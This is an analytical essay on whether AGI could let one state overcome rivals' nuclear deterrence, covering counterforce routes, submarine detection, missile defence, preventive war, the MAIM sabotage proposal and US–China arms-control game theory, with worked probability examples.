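One bold prediction about AGI is that the first state to build it could dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this a decisive strategic advantage. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the military lead would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He also considers it plausible that a head start of a few months would be enough.

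Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its enemies with cyber weapons or drones but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent that retaliation and dictate terms to everyone.

### Three routes to a decisive advantage

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put "wonder weapons" first among five security problems that AGI might cause. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. Such a system might launch a "splendid first cyber strike", as Mitre calls it, which would leave the enemy unable to strike back with its own cyber weapons, but the attacker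 would still have to deal with the enemy's nuclear missiles.

A second route is planning so good that no human staff could keep up. A third is new physical weapons, such as sensors that reveal every submarine or a shield that stops every missile. All three routes depend on the same four conditions.

| Route | The invention is possible | The state can build enough of it | It works without a full test | It stays ahead of countermeasures |
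|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming cyber strike | Every important enemy network has a flaw that AI can find | Hackers hold access to all of them at the same hour | Rehearsals on copies match the real, secret networks | The enemy does not patch, disconnect or replace its systems first |
| Superhuman planning | Much better plans exist for the available forces | Units can carry out the plans at the necessary speed | The model's picture of the enemy is accurate | The enemy does not scatter, choose at random or use similar AI |
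| New weapons | The laws of physics allow them | Factories can produce them in large numbers | They work the first time in a real war | The enemy does not adapt before they are ready |

If each of the four conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24%. They may not be independent, because an AGI that could invent a weapon might also be good at designing a factory to make it.

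AI has made progress on the first condition in software, where it has found flaws that people missed for decades. Quantity is harder to achieve. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and an army that has learned to use it. Mitre adds that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

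A small lead may also not be enough to stay ahead of countermeasures. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a state might need AI many generations better than its rival's, and that the rival could catch up by stealing the leading model. The seven-month lead that IAPS estimated for American models would be useful in a hacking contest but is very short for building a fleet of satellites.

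### Why a weaker state can still deter a stronger one

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. When states have nuclear weapons, war is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one.

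North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Even if AGI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea could still destroy cities. To overcome this deterrent, the United States would have to use AGI to eliminate the weapons, prevent North Korea from ordering their use, or stop them from reaching their targets.

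Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined these three possibilities in the Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* and discussed them on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think it unlikely that a country could escape retaliation completely, though they stress that nobody can be certain about future technology.

### Finding submarines and missile trucks

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint sonar signals, satellite images of surface wakes, and magnetic measurements that can reveal a steel hull.

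*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state with a large AI lead might find and follow submarines. Hundreds of radar satellites would search for wakes, laser satellites would search for submarines as deep as 200 metres, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. But the radar method works only on moving submarines and in some conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and today's drones have little endurance.

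The hunted side would also respond. It could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, beyond the reach of enemy navies. However, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

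Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, and AI is better suited to finding those. Software can learn from parades what the trucks look like, then search far more satellite images than people could. Crews can often counter this cheaply by driving at night, hiding under netting or bridges, and sending out decoys. A state in a crisis could also attack the satellites that watch the roads, although that would be a dangerous escalation.

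In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist of RAND applies the idea of a "fog of war machine" to nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that Geist thinks such deception could preserve deterrence. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer. This claim has the same weakness as RAND's argument about sensor fusion on the battlefield. Winter-Levy agrees that the search is very difficult but would not go as far as Geist.

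### Twelve submarines

An attacker needs extraordinary accuracy because missing even one submarine could be disastrous. Suppose a country has 12 missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If every attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 12 is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, or 54%

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines would have a 46% chance of missing at least one, which could carry as many as 200 warheads. For a 99% chance of destroying the whole fleet, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each submarine. If the attacker had overestimated its chance against each submarine, and the true figure were 90%, its chance of destroying all 12 would fall from 54% to 28%.

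This calculation could be wrong because the attacks may not be independent. If all 12 submarines had the same noisy pump, an attacker who learned to recognise its sound could find the whole fleet. But if the defender had secretly replaced the pumps, an attacker relying on that sound might find none. In the table, the average chance of destroying each submarine stays at about 95%, and only the degree to which the results depend on a shared cause changes.

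| What the results depend on | Chance of destroying all 12 | Chance that all 12 survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack succeeds or fails independently | 54% | Almost zero |
| The method has a 96% chance of working, and then destroys each submarine 99% of the time | 85% | 4% |
| The method has a 95% chance of working, and then destroys every submarine | 95% | 5% |

A shared flaw therefore makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. Defenders can protect themselves by using different submarine designs and keeping other nuclear weapons on trucks and aircraft and in underground silos. If the country also had 100 missile trucks, and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the attacker's chance of destroying every truck and every submarine would be only about 20%.

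*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth attempting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V* is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, π is its chance of success, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of trying. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10, in arbitrary units. If the submarines were the enemy's only nuclear weapons, the attack would require a prize of about 870 at a 54% chance of success, but only about 63 at 95%. A single shared flaw could therefore make a reckless attack look worthwhile in this calculation, even though the attacker had not become any better at destroying the average submarine.

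The attacker could never test the 95% figure, because it could practise against one of its own submarines but not against the enemy's whole fleet on the day of a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

### Attacking the order to retaliate

Instead of finding the weapons, an attacker could try to stop the enemy from ordering their use. The American system for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker find flying command posts or break into computer networks, but it would do little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which are protected by depth rather than secrecy.

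Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible danger and the hardest to assess. Past cyber operations, as Sulmeyer describes them, have been mostly tactical and offer little evidence that a cyber attack could disarm a nuclear power. But nobody outside the governments concerned knows how many flaws their nuclear networks contain.

An attack on the network might only delay retaliation, but a delay could still help an attacker that needed another hour to find the submarines. The attacker would have to disrupt many separate systems at once without being detected, because a government that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

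Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. A British submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which its commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to retaliate automatically if the national command appeared to have been destroyed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated nuclear decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a system might make an attack on the leaders pointless, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

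### A shield against missiles

Missile defence has to work in less than 30 minutes, the rough flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. The warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that are much cheaper than the interceptors. AI could help separate warheads from decoys and predict their paths. Even so, if one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads and the defence had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 13% chance of stopping them all.

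Price is the other obstacle. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale expects AI to automate engineering and cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

That forecast is hard to reconcile with Pimpale's own figures. At two space-launch companies, research and administration made up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production, which Pimpale thinks is possible because factories employ many engineers and the prices of parts include design costs.

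Even a tenfold cut in interceptor prices might not be enough. Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. A tenfold cut would make the prices equal, but in Pimpale's example of a successful defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. The attacker might also use AI to make cheaper decoys.

A perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon notes that states could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country. AGI might help find such weapons too, but each new defense would add another system that had to work the first time it faced a real attack.

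### How much retaliation is too much?

Even an imperfect strike could greatly reduce the damage an enemy could inflict. If an attacker destroyed 295 of an enemy's 300 nuclear weapons, the remaining five might kill millions of people, but far fewer than all 300 would.

Nuclear strategists disagree about how much an attacker gains by destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. One view is that it gains nothing useful, because losing even a few of its own cities would be so terrible. American governments have long preferred damage limitation, because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. AI is more likely to help with damage limitation than to guarantee a perfect strike, so this dispute may matter more than whether an attacker can find every submarine.

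The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a test of whether a large nuclear lead brings political control. The United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack, and they did not want another war. This is only one case, and another government might have acted differently.

The evidence for the steps towards a strategic monopoly is very uneven.

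| Step in the argument | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can find many unknown software flaws | Strong, from tests and from flaws that developers have since repaired |
| AI can help find mobile targets | Some, from wars in which the enemy could do little to disrupt the search |
| A navy can track missile submarines | Some, from the Cold War, but never a whole fleet at once |
| AI can disable a nuclear command network | No public evidence |
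| A defence can stop a large nuclear attack | None |
| AGI can invent a weapon that makes retaliation impossible | None, and AGI itself is still hypothetical |

### How a false belief could start a war

Even if no such weapon is possible, leaders might fight because they believe it is. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND calls this danger preventive attack, an attack to stop a rival before it grows too strong. A government might bomb data centres or chip factories, sabotage software or even assassinate researchers.

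A government could start a preventive war because it overestimates the threat from a rival's AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it values its independence at 100 and expects to lose 25 by attacking, including the risk of a wider war. If it believes the rival's AGI has a 40% chance of ending its independence, it expects to lose 40 by waiting, so attacking looks better. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss from waiting is only 1, and waiting would have been better.

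*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the decision to strike first and finds that fear of retaliation makes waiting safer in a nuclear standoff but not in a race to AGI. This result assumes that the winner of the race will dominate completely and leave the loser no second strike. Anyone who accepts that assumption will find preventive attack tempting, but the model provides no evidence for it.

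A RAND exercise provides weak evidence that such beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. The exercise was a simulation, so it does not show what a president would do.

There are good reasons to doubt that leaders would act on such fears. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked it. Mueller notes that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them. In *Disrupting Deterrence*, an earlier RAND study, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues (2022) found that single technologies rarely cause deterrence to fail. They expected more danger from several technologies together, especially if an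 attacker thought it could paralyse the defender long enough to seize its objective. In Taiwan's case, China might need to believe only that it could delay American forces for a few weeks.

Nuclear forces could also become more dangerous long before anyone attacked. A government that feared losing its missiles might build more of them, plan to launch them on the first warning of an attack, or let junior officers order their use. It might also drive its missile trucks faster, making them harder to hit but more likely to crash.

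Researchers disagree about whether faster progress would help. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI, so a quicker and more open race might reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage argues that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and governments would probably be least willing to be open when they thought they were about to win the race.

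A sudden breakthrough would be the hardest case for deterrence. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI turns into military advantage with how quickly rivals can adapt. If the advantage came first, the rivals' weapons would be vulnerable for a time. Better analysis of existing satellite images might leave no visible trace, so a rival might not know it had to respond. A new network of ocean sensors or missile interceptors would take years to build and would be much easier to notice.

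### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states can prevent a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If China expected an American project to produce superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, though the three think they would probably be unnecessary. The United States could do the same to China, so neither would expect to finish such a project alone.

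They argue that this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it before it opened. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres confirm that such buildings are vulnerable, but the strikes came during a war, so they are not evidence that a threat of sabotage can stop a government from developing AI.

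Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments keep the standoff stable by agreeing on what each kind of attack means and putting data centres far from cities. Inspections could show which centres run only ordinary services. AI inspectors might check a project without revealing its secrets to the other government, but nobody has shown that two rivals would trust such a system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that MAIM could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Developers will probably protect important projects better against hackers and spies. If that stopped covert sabotage from working, a rival might have only missiles left, and might fire them at the wrong data centre because it misunderstood what was happening inside.

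MAIM also works only if both governments believe in it. A leader who considered AGI harmless would not expect an attack and might cross a red line without noticing. That line would be hard to define because AI is improving quickly, and a model that seemed acceptable at one inspection might look threatening at the next.

Sabotage would also not stop progress permanently, because better chips and algorithms could eventually let developers train dangerous systems without one huge, easily bombed data centre. Threats to retaliate for sabotage would be even less credible if the saboteur expected to stay hidden, since a state cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. MAIM might therefore delay dangerous systems, but states would need another policy to follow it.

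### What Washington and Beijing could agree on

RAND has also described the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does what seems best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose the United States and China each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then gets more points by racing, whatever the other does, but both would get more by holding back together than by racing together.

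Racing to build AGI becomes less attractive if AGI is less useful as a weapon, and a race more dangerous, than the players first thought. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the reward for racing alone from 4 points to 3, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. They also reduce the reward when both sides race from 2 to 1, because haste could lead to a catastrophe. A side then gains nothing by racing if it trusts the other to hold back. But if it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing too, because it gets 1 point instead of 0. The numbers are illustrative, but by this reasoning an agreement would require both a realistic view of AGI and a way to check compliance.

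Checking would be difficult because the same data centre can serve both hospitals and weapons designers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or digital markings. Leading states and companies would agree on the standards and shut out firms that refused them. Fearon thinks Washington and Beijing also share an interest in keeping AI from helping small groups make biological weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

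States can take some protective steps without an agreement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making America's AI industry harder to cripple and preparing to counter an enemy's new AI weapons quickly. A state that could survive being second to develop AGI would have less reason to attack the state that was first. Nuclear forces may take the longest to improve. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Decoys, better-protected networks and new patrol routes would take less time, so a government worried about a sudden breakthrough could start with those.
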